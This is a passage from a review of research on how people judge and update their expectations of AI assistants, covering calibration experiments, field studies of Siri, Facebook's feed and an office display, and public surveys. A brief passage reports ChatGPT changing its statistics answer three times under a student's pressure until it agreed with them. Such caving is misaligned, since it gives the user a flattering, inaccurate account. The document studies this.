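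Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people for their expectations of the AI after every answer. Participants worked through ten items each in grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. A script supplied the AI's answers and fixed how often they were right on each task. Expectations carried over from one task to the next. A person who finished a task ten points more optimistic than someone else started the next one three to four points more optimistic. Such expectations are a poor guide when an assistant is good at grammar and bad at planning travel.

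Within a task, people revised their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. If the next answer is wrong, the tally becomes seven out of eleven, so the expectation should fall to about 64%. Moving half as far would take it to 67%.

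But few individual reports moved at this "half speed". Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved by close to the full Bayesian amount on average, although selecting only the reports that moved is bound to make people look more responsive. The "half speed" was mostly an average of reports that did not move and reports that moved a lot. An unchanged report is also hard to interpret. It could come from a person who learned nothing, one whose expectation fell from 70% to 67% but who answers in round tens, or one who was tired of moving the slider. The same doubt applies to the unchanged beliefs in Vafa and colleagues' pilot.

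### Judging an answer on the screen

People's prior expectations affect whether they ask an assistant a question, but once it replies, they have to decide whether to believe the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how people make that decision. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

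The researchers compared people's confidence in each answer with the model's own. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer over the alternatives, a number that users normally don't see. People's confidence matched overall accuracy much less well than the model's did (the calibration gap). On the exam questions, this was mainly because people were too confident. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well (the discrimination gap). When the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one, the model was more confident in the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 59 to 60% for people and 50% for guessing. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

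To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers into bands by confidence and took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This is a mean absolute error calculated over bands instead of tasks. It does not show whether people were overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers needed separate graphs to show that they were overconfident.

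They then varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted the bare answers least. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is no real difference. The employees in Brachman and colleagues' interviews made the same mistake when they judged a chatbot's responses by their length.

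In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Wording that expressed doubt worked better than length. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. They selected these responses from existing data, so how well the approach would work on new users is untested. The matched wording also didn't help people answer the exam questions correctly themselves, because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

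A model's own confidence is an unreliable standard for judging people's predictions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could complete, even after repeated failures. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six newer models on guessing writers' ages and calculated signed error as stated confidence minus accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, an error of −0.27. Three of the other models did about as well as chance but reported confidence of 73 to 88%. A user who relied on the models' stated confidence would underestimate Claude Fable 5 and overestimate those three. Tests of the public therefore need measured success rates as their reference standard, even if a particular model's confidence is accurate.

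### Who chooses the tasks

Dreyfuss and Raux could have reported accurate numbers showing that the public expects too much of ChatGPT if they had used only the easy half of their problems, or too little if they had used only the hard half.

Steyvers and colleagues chose exam questions that covered the range of the model's confidence fairly evenly, so the set included far more questions the model was unsure about than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the selected questions right, and PaLM 2 got 50%. Selecting questions this way was sensible for studying whether people can tell good answers from bad. But a participant with an accurate idea of how these models usually perform would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions, so the size of the overestimate doesn't carry over to everyday use.

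Different fields have therefore collected evidence for opposite conclusions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports abundant evidence that people overestimate AI in professional settings. It also cites experiments in which consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks they considered subjective, even though algorithms often did better than people at those tasks. Whether the public trusts AI too much depends on what people are using it for.

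Benchmark questions are a particularly unrepresentative sample of what people ask chatbots. Few people ask a multiple-choice question about what Hume thought morality was based on. They ask for a letter of complaint, a meal plan or help with a landlord, and these have no single right answer for a researcher to score. Benchmarks also supply a complete, carefully worded question. Part of the skill of using an assistant at home is knowing what to tell it, and asking people to predict how it will do on a ready-made question doesn't test that.

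People's expectations of an AI do not always predict which tasks they will give it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would do small everyday tasks with how they did them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday, though they almost certainly knew they could do this without help. Vafa and colleagues assume that people choose questions according to how likely they think the model is to answer correctly, but here the convenience of having an AI available probably mattered more.

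Researchers could make the tasks more typical by sampling from real conversations, such as the messages that Ammari and colleagues collected from students. But people send the requests they think will work, so these logs would leave out tasks they have wrongly given up on, such as Daniel's spreadsheet. To catch underestimates, researchers would also have to include tasks that people do without AI. They could, for example, ask office workers to list everything they did last week, then have the assistant try those tasks.

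### What a score leaves out

In the invented example, people overestimated the assistant on bus times by 0.30. Some might think it always has the live timetable. Others might have asked once and got the right answer, and others might assume any computer can do something so simple. The score is the same in each case, but a notice saying "this assistant can't see live timetables" would help only the first group.

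Researchers can find some of the reasons by varying one thing at a time. For a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless. Only one answer in each pair was a mistake a person might make. In their example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. The more reasonable mistake is advice on where in the car to fit it, and the stranger one is a recommendation for baby food. About 450 current or expectant parents saw the more reasonable mistakes and about 450 saw the stranger ones. Expectations of the chatbot fell 80% further among those who saw the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Because the two kinds of answer were equally useless, the difference is good evidence that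 people were judging the chatbot by human standards. Dewey answered most questions well, so the parents who lost interest in it were probably underestimating it.

Even a well-designed experiment explains only part of what people expect. In the mathematics study, how hard a problem was for humans explained about 12% of the variation in people's estimates for ChatGPT. Some of the rest came from people who were optimistic or pessimistic about every problem, and researchers can't tell why from the estimates alone. Asking for a reason after a prediction, as Vafa and colleagues did, takes little time and could be extended with follow-up questions. For example, an interviewer could ask anyone who gave the bus question a 90% chance where the assistant would look up the time.

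## Studies of people using systems in daily life

People in a prediction experiment spend about an hour with the AI, usually on tasks someone else chose. Someone who uses an assistant every week has far more evidence about it, so their errors might shrink with time. To find out, researchers have to go back to the same people or obtain a record of what they did, and both are difficult. One of the open questions Sanchez and colleagues list for their workshop is how to capture mental models that keep changing through use.

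### A display on the manager's door

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) spent six weeks studying eight workers in a university's human resources department who knew nothing about programming. The researchers put screens outside four managers' offices. Each screen glowed somewhere between red and green to show whether the manager was likely to welcome an interruption. Software on the manager's computer set the colour using signals such as talking, typing and mouse movements. For three months beforehand, the managers had told the software once an hour how interruptible they were, and it had learned which signals went with which answers. The researchers then turned off the learning so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that didn't change.

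The researchers interviewed each worker five times, once before the screens went up and then about once a week. They asked what the system could sense, which signals mattered most and how it turned them into a colour. The workers then had to use their answers to explain something they had seen the display do.

The most common guesses about the signals were the manager's calendar, talking, and the keyboard and mouse. The software did not use the calendar, but it used the others for most or all of the managers. Over the weeks, the workers named fewer signals, and a larger share of them were right. But the average number of correct signals hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. The workers had dropped wrong ideas without gaining right ones, and not always for good reasons. One correctly ruled out cameras, but on the grounds that they were "too Big Brother". Another held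 a conversation in her manager's office and noticed that the display didn't change. This was a sensible test, but it led her to conclude wrongly that the system was not using sound, which was a new mechanism error.

The workers' overall theories barely changed:

- Two thought the system went through a list of rules, such as turning bright red if the manager was on the phone.
- Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was.
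- Three thought it compared the current level of activity with past levels, which was closest to the truth.
- One thought the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office.

The last of these workers kept the remote-control theory throughout the study. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, the worker suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing but "hadn't hit the key". Wrong colours could not disprove this theory, because the worker could attribute each one to the manager's oversight.

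One of the two groups of workers had a display that also named up to three signals behind the current colour, but this made no measurable difference. Workers who learned about a signal from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next interview, except for sound. The worker who thought the manager set the colour by remote control was in this group, and took the extra lines as the manager's justification for choosing that colour. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the forgetting suggests that any benefit was small.

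The workers also had little need for a better theory. They could look through the manager's door, and in 43 short surveys at the screens, they reported only nine times that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt. They rarely discussed the system with each other, in some cases because they thought that would be "cheating". Tullio and colleagues argue that the stability of the theories makes the interviews more reliable. However, people who answer the same questions week after week may repeat old answers to be consistent, and several workers said at the end that they had little confidence in their theories.

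Daily use did teach workers about one important limit. The software couldn't tell when a manager had left the room, so it sometimes showed an absent manager as available, and workers often complained about this in interviews. A worker could learn not to trust a green screen outside an empty office and still be wrong about what made it green. Regular use may therefore correct a mistake about what a system can do without correcting the underlying mistake about how it works.

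### Showing people the posts they had missed

Unlike the office workers, who knew that a system was producing the colours, many Facebook users in the early 2010s did not know that an algorithm selected which of their friends' posts appeared in their news feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post and to say whether it would appear in their feed.

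Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) were unaware that an algorithm selected the posts. They thought every post appeared and that they missed some by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Social Science Space, reporting on a talk about the research, describes this group as "not aware or uncertain", so some of them may have had no firm belief.

Participants who knew about the algorithm used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for those who didn't know. They had also all adjusted their feed settings. But they had not been on the site longer than the others, and they did not have noticeably more friends. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the algorithm, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with such a system to discover the algorithm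 without outside help. The causation could also be reversed, since someone who suspects a filter has more reason to look for its settings.

The researchers then showed participants which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out of their feeds. Their program, FeedVis, collected up to a week of posts by a participant's friends and checked which ones Facebook had placed in the feed. One column showed only the posts in the feed, on a blue background, and a second showed all the posts, with the hidden ones in white. Another view sorted friends by how many of their posts appeared in the feed. The researchers interviewed participants while they looked at the two columns, and then let them move friends and posts between the categories to show what they would have preferred.

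A researcher has to ask about the feed before opening FeedVis, because afterwards nobody can answer as if they had never seen the white posts. Using each person's own feed also matters, because simply explaining that Facebook filters posts would have corrected the same error without revealing what people had concluded from it. Eleven of the previously unaware participants found that they had been wrong about friends whose posts Facebook had hidden. Seven had assumed that these friends never posted. One had never seen a particular friend's posts and had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". An interviewer who asked only how Facebook worked would probably not have heard about the friendship.

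Many participants were angry at first, especially when Facebook had hidden posts from close friends or family. By the end of the session, more than half appreciated the filter, after seeing how many of the hidden posts were things like birthday messages between other people.

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants to ask what had changed. Thirty people replied, and 83% of them said they used Facebook differently. Thirteen had started using the feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by liking a friend's post to keep seeing that friend in the feed, or by liking fewer posts because each like might affect the feed. One had left Facebook altogether.

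These reports probably overstate the change. The email gave liking more posts and sorting by date as examples of possible changes, which may have prompted some of the answers. The researchers also had no usage records to check the answers against. FeedVis showed people which posts Facebook had hidden but not why. Participants learned that their feed was incomplete, but their new ideas about how to influence it could have been as wrong as the belief they had given up.

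The same technique would suit AI assistants. A person who asks a question sees only one of the replies the assistant could have given. Researchers could first ask the person how much the reply would vary if they asked again, then run the same question 20 times and show them all the replies side by side. Someone who had trusted a confident answer about their pension might find that six of the other replies contradicted it, and could then tell the interviewer what they had already done based on the first answer.

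### How early failures put people off Siri

People can learn an assistant's limits from its repeated failures, without any special tool, but what they learn may go out of date. Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana, the voice assistants made by Apple, Google and Microsoft, for *Like Having a Really bad PA*. These products could do far less than AI assistants can now, so the findings are historical.

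All but one of the 14 users began by playing with the assistant, for instance by asking it for a joke. Its designers had written the jokes in advance, so this usually went well. Luger and Sellen think the humour made people expect more intelligence than the assistant had. When users asked for something they needed, it often misheard them or only offered a web search. Most people gave up after two to six failures at an important task. "I gave it the benefit of the doubt", said Sarah, a magazine editor, before she decided that it was "always going to be rubbish". People like her then used the assistant for little more than weather, alarms and reminders. Allan, a PhD student, stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failed attempts.

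That was a reasonable response to the product they had, but someone who has stopped asking for cinema tickets has no way of noticing when a later version can book them. Luger and Sellen spoke to each person only once, so they could not measure how many improvements people missed. They found that users with less technical knowledge were more likely to see the assistant as unable to learn, and then experimented less. Users who had heard about a software update said that voice recognition had improved, though they often wondered whether they were imagining it.

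Less technical users also tended to blame themselves for failures, unlike the novices in Rapp's study, who thought ChatGPT was producing nonsense on its own. Users who think they chose the wrong words may never find out that no wording would have worked.

Two of the 14 took a different approach. One, a consultant called Graham, read about Siri's abilities online and tested them systematically. He told Siri who his parents were, and could then ask it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Other users had much the same software but probably wouldn't have thought to try this. Graham had a strong practical reason to persist, so his success doesn't show that ordinary use would have taught the others as much.

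### Whether practice with AI assistants corrects errors

Ammari and colleagues studied students who donated their entire ChatGPT histories, which covered December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers sorted the messages into 42 types and examined which types in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the following week.

Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of heavier use by students the following week, while messages about its limitations predicted lighter use. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a conversation that has gone wrong gets back on track. A big assignment could also explain the link, by producing more apologies one week and more messages the next. The count also included apologies that didn't help. In one conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised in 15 without producing working code, and the student gave up.

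One session of 141 turns shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from a log. Early on, a student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times, finally agreeing with the student. Much later, they disagreed about a mistake in a line of code. The student typed "ur wrong" and submitted the same line three times, but ChatGPT stuck to its correct answer. The student may have learned from the first episode that ChatGPT gives in to pressure and wanted to test this. They may equally have been sure the code was right, or just annoyed.

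Ammari and colleagues did not interview students, so they could only infer students' expectations from what the students typed next. Their study therefore shows that many students kept using ChatGPT despite its errors, but not whether the students got better at predicting those errors.

A much larger set of logs suggests that people's habits change little with practice. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Those who used it on more days wrote more complex requests and completed more of their tasks. Tracking each person from the start showed that these heavier users had already been different in their earliest conversations, so a comparison at a single moment could mistake this difference for an effect of practice. As individuals kept using Copilot, their rate of completed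 tasks rose by no more than 2%.

This figure is a poor measure of skill. A language model judged from each transcript whether the user had completed a task, and when two people judged a sample of the same conversations, they agreed on only 62% of them. In a second set of logs, many conversations marked "incomplete" had no real task, because the user had typed something like "Hi". The evidence that habits are stable is stronger, since what people used Copilot for was also stable. Hicke and Tomlinson also cite work by Zhu and colleagues on other chat logs, which found that people settle into their ways of wording requests within the first three to five conversations.

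The range of tasks people used Copilot for narrowed by roughly 10 to 30%. They may have learned what it was good at and stuck to that, in which case their expectations had become more accurate. Or they may have given up on everything that failed once or twice, as the Siri users did. Logs don't record the requests that people never make, so they can't show which explanation is right.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured confidence, which neither set of logs did. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that had access to their conversations from previous days, others used one that had access to their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information. People in all three groups came to see the chatbot as more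 competent and useful, and repeated use contributed more to this than personalisation did.

Such a rise could make people's expectations more or less accurate. Suppose someone expects good advice 60% of the time on Monday and 75% of the time on Friday. If the chatbot's advice is good 70% of the time, the error has halved, from 10 percentage points to 5. If it is good only half the time, the error has grown from 10 points to 25. Akbulut and colleagues studied perceptions and did not set out to score the advice, which would be difficult for a question about a strained friendship. They also excluded anyone who missed a day, so people who found the chatbot useless may have dropped out, leaving a more satisfied group.

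These studies give some evidence that repeated use raises confidence, but none that it makes people better judges of what an AI assistant can do. They don't rule that out, because none of them compared people's expectations with measured performance at the beginning and the end. The clearest sign of learning in daily use is the office workers' discovery that the display could not detect when a manager was out.

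### Those who stopped and those who never started

Following people over time can reveal things a single interview would miss. If Tullio and colleagues had visited only in the final week, they would have heard workers' few remaining ideas about sensors but missed the many they had discarded. Records of behaviour can also correct a misleading impression, as when the Copilot logs showed that heavy users had not acquired their habits through practice.

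Most of these studies recruited people who already used the system. Luger and Sellen sought participants with at least a month of regular use, and all but one of the Facebook participants visited the site daily. The Copilot logs include people who tried it on a single day, but don't record why they stopped. People who have never opened an assistant because they assume it couldn't help them don't appear in any log. Some of them may be among the people who underestimate AI the most, and a researcher who studies only users will make the public look more optimistic about AI than it is.

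To find out how using an assistant changes people's beliefs about it, a researcher could recruit people who have never used one and give a randomly chosen half of them access for three months. Random assignment is needed because people who expect little from an assistant are less likely to start using one. Both groups would predict how well the assistant would do on a set of everyday tasks at the start, and on a new set at the end. The researcher would have to test the assistant both times, in case an update had changed it. If prediction errors shrank more in the group with access, practice would be the likely reason, and the researcher could use that group's logs and interviews to find out which experiences had changed their minds.

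## Surveys that ask the public how AI works and what it can do

A survey can reach people who have never used an AI assistant, and a good one can estimate how common a belief is when interviewers have heard it from only two or three people. But respondents mostly choose from answers the researchers wrote, so a belief the researchers didn't think of won't be among the options, and the results won't show that it is missing.

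The risk researchers Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman avoided this problem by interviewing people first. Their book *Risk Communication* (2002) describes how to find out what the public misunderstands about a hazard. Researchers map what experts know and hold open-ended interviews with lay people. They turn the interviewees' answers into a questionnaire for a much larger sample. Then they write a message to help the public understand the hazard, and test it on readers before it goes out.

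### Radon in the basement

Radon, one of their main examples, is an invisible, odorless radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. The researchers diagrammed what experts knew about its causes and effects, tracing the gas from the soil through cracks in the foundations to the indoor air and people's lungs. The interviewers then started with little more than "Tell me about radon" and asked people to say more about whatever they brought up. They saved specific questions for later, because asking about cracks in the foundations first would tell the interviewee how radon gets in.

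Some people wrongly believed that radon contaminates a house permanently. Half of any amount of radon decays in just under four days, so the air soon clears once a contractor has stopped more from getting in. The mistake gives people a sensible reason not to test their homes, because they would take a high reading to mean only that the house was ruined. A leaflet full of correct figures about cancer might not change their minds. Researchers who wrote a questionnaire straight from the experts' diagram would probably never have asked about permanent contamination, because it isn't in the diagram.

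The questionnaire shows which false beliefs are common enough to address in a leaflet. When the team compared leaflets written this way with one from the US Environmental Protection Agency, readers remembered facts roughly equally well, but those who read the agency's leaflet were worse at working out what someone with a high reading should do. Kieras and Bovair thought a lesson about a device should help people make the same sort of inference.

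Most surveys about AI cover only one or two of these steps. Some measure how common certain beliefs are, but their answer options aren't based on published interviews. Others record people's opinions of a warning without testing whether it changes their behavior.

### What a chatbot does with a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, weighting the answers to match the population. They made the full dataset public, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed it. One question was about what an AI system is doing when it answers somebody:

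| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human in the background, who writes the answer | 6% |

By contrast, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. So the public's functional model is reasonably good but its structural model is poor, as one would expect when people can use a product but can't look inside it.

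At least 22% of people had some reason for choosing prediction, the correct answer, even though the 28% who chose it is close to the 25% expected from blind guessing among four answers. Blind guessers would pick each answer equally often, and only 6% of people picked the hidden human. So at most 24% of the sample guessed blindly, and they account for at most 6 of the 28 percentage points.

People without a settled view, though, usually rule out whatever sounds silly and choose the most reasonable option left instead of guessing blindly. Payne's bank customers did something similar when they worked out on the spot what the card must contain. The four shares add up to 100%, so people who had never thought about the question aren't counted separately. Some of the 45% may have believed in the database for years, while others may have first come across the idea in the survey. The figure could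 also change with the questions asked just before, as the students' thermostat answers did.

The scoring is also open to question. By August 2025, many chatbots could search the web and often showed users when they were searching. Someone who had watched a chatbot search and return links had decent grounds for choosing "looking up". The word "exact" makes that answer wrong, since the model still writes the reply itself. The correct option describes the system as "guessing", which may sound disparaging to someone whose chatbot is usually right. A respondent who understood that chatbots can both search and write would have had to decide which step the researchers meant. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by specifying a chatbot without internet access, or by asking about searching and writing separately.

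None of that makes the 21% who chose the script right. They hold more or less Ruth's theory, that the company has written the answers in advance. The same theory came up in answers to a question about how AI systems learn to write. On that question, 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% said that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This last group is partly right, since developers do train models on some sample answers.

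Regular users did no better than anyone else on the main question, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% the database. Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know how AI learns to write. Users may do better on that question because they can read in an article that developers trained a model on the internet's text, but the screen shows the same finished reply whether the model predicted it or fetched it. The office workers in Tullio's study also spent weeks with a display without understanding much better how it worked.

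People who feel knowledgeable about AI do not seem to understand it much better than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people who claimed more experience with AI held similar views on regulating it to people who scored low on its knowledge questions. Views on regulation do not measure understanding, and the group has an interest in the result. Still, the finding gives researchers a reason to test what people know rather than only ask them how much they know.

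### Whether the wrong mechanism leads to the wrong expectation

Mishra suspects that the database belief makes people trust chatbots too much, because they have no reason to doubt an answer they think comes from a store of verified facts. This is plausible, and it seems to fit CNTI's interviewees, who took links as an assurance of accuracy. But the survey measured errors about how chatbots work, so it cannot show what people expect a chatbot to get right. Daniel, for example, would have answered the survey question correctly even though he was wrong about his spreadsheet.

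Another of its questions was about what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate." About half the sample (51%) knew that it means making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

These figures limit how closely the two errors can go together. Even if everyone who chose prediction also knew about hallucinations, they would account for only 28 of the 51 percentage points, and the other 23 would have to come from people who were wrong about the mechanism. So at least 23% of American adults knew that chatbots make things up but believed that they consult a database, recite a script or have a human typing. The true share is probably higher. Someone could easily use the public dataset to check whether people who chose the database did worse on hallucinations than people who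 chose prediction, which would test Mishra's suspicion better than either percentage alone.

Mishra also takes the 51% to mean that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. That goes too far if people were interpreting jargon. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant, but has never heard this called a hallucination, could easily get the question wrong. The test of PatchLens users had the same problem with the word "weights". Non-users did better than users on the hallucination question, by 52% to 49%, but the difference may be chance, because the margin of error was 3.2 points for the full sample and must be larger for either group.

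### Mistakes, trust and checking

The public seems to understand AI better when survey questions use plainer language. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The researchers work for Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, and for the research arm of the Ad Council, which runs public information campaigns. In the survey, 70% of respondents thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. More than half also said that it does each of the following at least sometimes: get facts wrong, make up things that don't exist, contradict experts, make typing and grammar errors, and ignore instructions.

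Everyone in the survey first read a short definition of generative AI as technology that creates new content "based on patterns it has learned" from existing data. Including a definition was reasonable because 11% of the sample had little or no idea what generative AI was. But respondents had therefore just read a little about how it works, and some may have thought of mistakes more readily as a result.

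The share of people who appear to know about AI's mistakes depends heavily on how researchers ask. Kelley and colleagues cite two other US surveys. In one, respondents evaluated fictional scenarios, and 27% of them mentioned failures such as hallucinations. In the other, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, people explained in their own words how they rated AI's risks to society, and only 3% both rated the risks very high and gave AI's mistakes as the reason. These two surveys and Kelley and colleagues' own asked different enough questions that all the figures could be right. Most people will agree that AI makes mistakes when a researcher suggests it, but far fewer think of it unprompted, and people reading a chatbot's answer at home usually have nobody to prompt them.

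Although every current model makes some mistakes, the 70% does not show how many people have accurate expectations, because "sometimes" does not specify a rate. One person may use it for one answer in fifty and another for one in three, and they may be thinking of different tasks. Someone who says that AI makes mistakes "very often" could be right about crossword clues but badly underestimate how well it writes letters. Researchers would need a prediction task to measure how people misjudge what AI can do.

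The survey is more informative about what goes with trust. Only 11% of respondents found AI's results very trustworthy. Kelley and colleagues found that, of people's other answers, how useful they thought AI was had by far the strongest association with high trust. The odds of high trust were about 21 times as high among people who thought AI very or extremely useful as among those who thought it useless. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so the first group wasn't necessarily 21 times as likely to trust AI. For example, if 10% of the people who thought AI useless had high trust in it, their odds would be 1 to 9, and 21 times those odds would be 21 to 9, or 70%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 54, and it can't show which came first. People may trust AI because they find it useful, or find it useful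 because they trust it enough to act on its results.

People who described themselves as very familiar with generative AI had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results and 2.6 times the odds of thinking that it often makes mistakes. These views can both be reasonable, since a person who knows what AI does well and what it does badly can still trust it a good deal.

In a poll that Quinnipiac University (2026) published in March, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI's information hardly ever or only some of the time, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. In the same poll, 51% said they used AI for research, and the university called the contrast between use and trust a striking contradiction. But trusting AI some of the time is right for anyone who can tell when to trust it, and the poll did not test whether people could.

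What people say about checking AI's output also needs to be read with care. About 75% of those who answered Kelley's question on checking said they do it at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the output to other online sources. A year later, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

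Both results can be true, because the same person may check a drug dose but not a synonym. Neither result shows whether people check the answers that need checking.

### Warnings, percentages and links

Kelley and colleagues also looked at the notices that companies attach to AI products. Respondents read hypothetical statements about generative AI and marked words with a positive or a negative highlighter. They disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but responded better to advice to check the results and send feedback.

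People have good reason to be irritated by a general warning, because it doesn't help them decide which reply to check. Neither does knowing that a chatbot predicts text. But the highlighters recorded what people liked, which may differ from what helps them. The radon researchers tested their leaflets by asking readers to work something out. A similar test here would give people a mixture of right and wrong answers under different notices and record which answers they checked.

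*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further in studying how a chatbot should indicate that an answer might be wrong. The researchers, several of whom did the work at Meta, interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 US users of AI, and then ran an experiment with 5,151 participants.

The interviewees, who were between 16 and 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about the side effects of a medicine. Some versions carried a label such as "high confidence", and others a figure such as 85%. Everyone wanted this information, but they disagreed about what it meant:

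- Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct.
- Others thought that it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate.
- Others again read it as how closely the answer followed its source. One said that 100% would mean it was "100% accurate to what the source said".
- One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

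Each interpretation of the 85% figure calls for different behaviour. If 85% of the statements in an answer are right, the reader should look for the wrong ones. If there is an 85% chance that the whole answer is right, there may be no wrong ones to find. If the figure describes how well the answer matches a web page, the reader should check whether the page is reliable. Several interviewees switched between meanings during the hour, apparently without noticing. Open interviews are meant to catch this kind of confusion, whereas a questionnaire asking how confident an AI should be before people rely on it would have collected answers that looked comparable even though respondents understood the question differently.

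Most people in the survey said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time. They mainly looked elsewhere or inspected the sources, and used the chatbot's stated confidence less. The experiment then varied the indicator, the subject (gardening, mathematics or medicine) and whether the answer was correct. Labels, percentages and sources had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

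The indicators' effect disappears once people learn whether an answer was correct, but this is a weak criticism because nobody needs a forecast of accuracy by then. At home, most people never find out, so the small effect beforehand is the relevant one. It is useful only if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which requires the confidence estimates behind the indicators to be accurate.

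### Failures people see and failures they miss

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of chatbot failure the public recognises. Users can notice some failures, such as an invented fact, but others happen before anyone types a prompt. The questionnaire used 24 short scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, in which an imaginary chatbot called Waso goes wrong. Each illustrated one of 12 types of failure, such as hallucination, poor training data or malicious use. In one scenario, the user is writing a trivia quiz and asks for all the African countries that begin with K. In another, the user asks for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers recruited 960 Americans through the research website Prolific, and each responded to a scenario.

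Inventing a chatbot was sensible, because people with strong opinions about ChatGPT might otherwise have let those opinions shape their answers. The researchers also checked their reading of the 24 scenarios with eight specialists in responsible AI. As a result, they reclassified two scenarios and accepted further plausible types of failure for four others, so a quarter of the cases were less clear-cut than they had first thought.

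Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that come from developers' decisions, such as how a company collected and used its training data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use AI competently without knowing about harmful practices in its development.

Like the blanks in the drawings of voice assistants, this finding is not evidence of false beliefs. Someone reading a bad recipe can't tell from the text whether it came from poor data, a chance error or a missing safeguard. Naming the wrong cause, or none, does a cook little harm if the cook still checks for nuts. The cause matters more to a voter or customer who wants to know whom to hold responsible. Many participants did have views on responsibility, and called on governments, companies and users to act.

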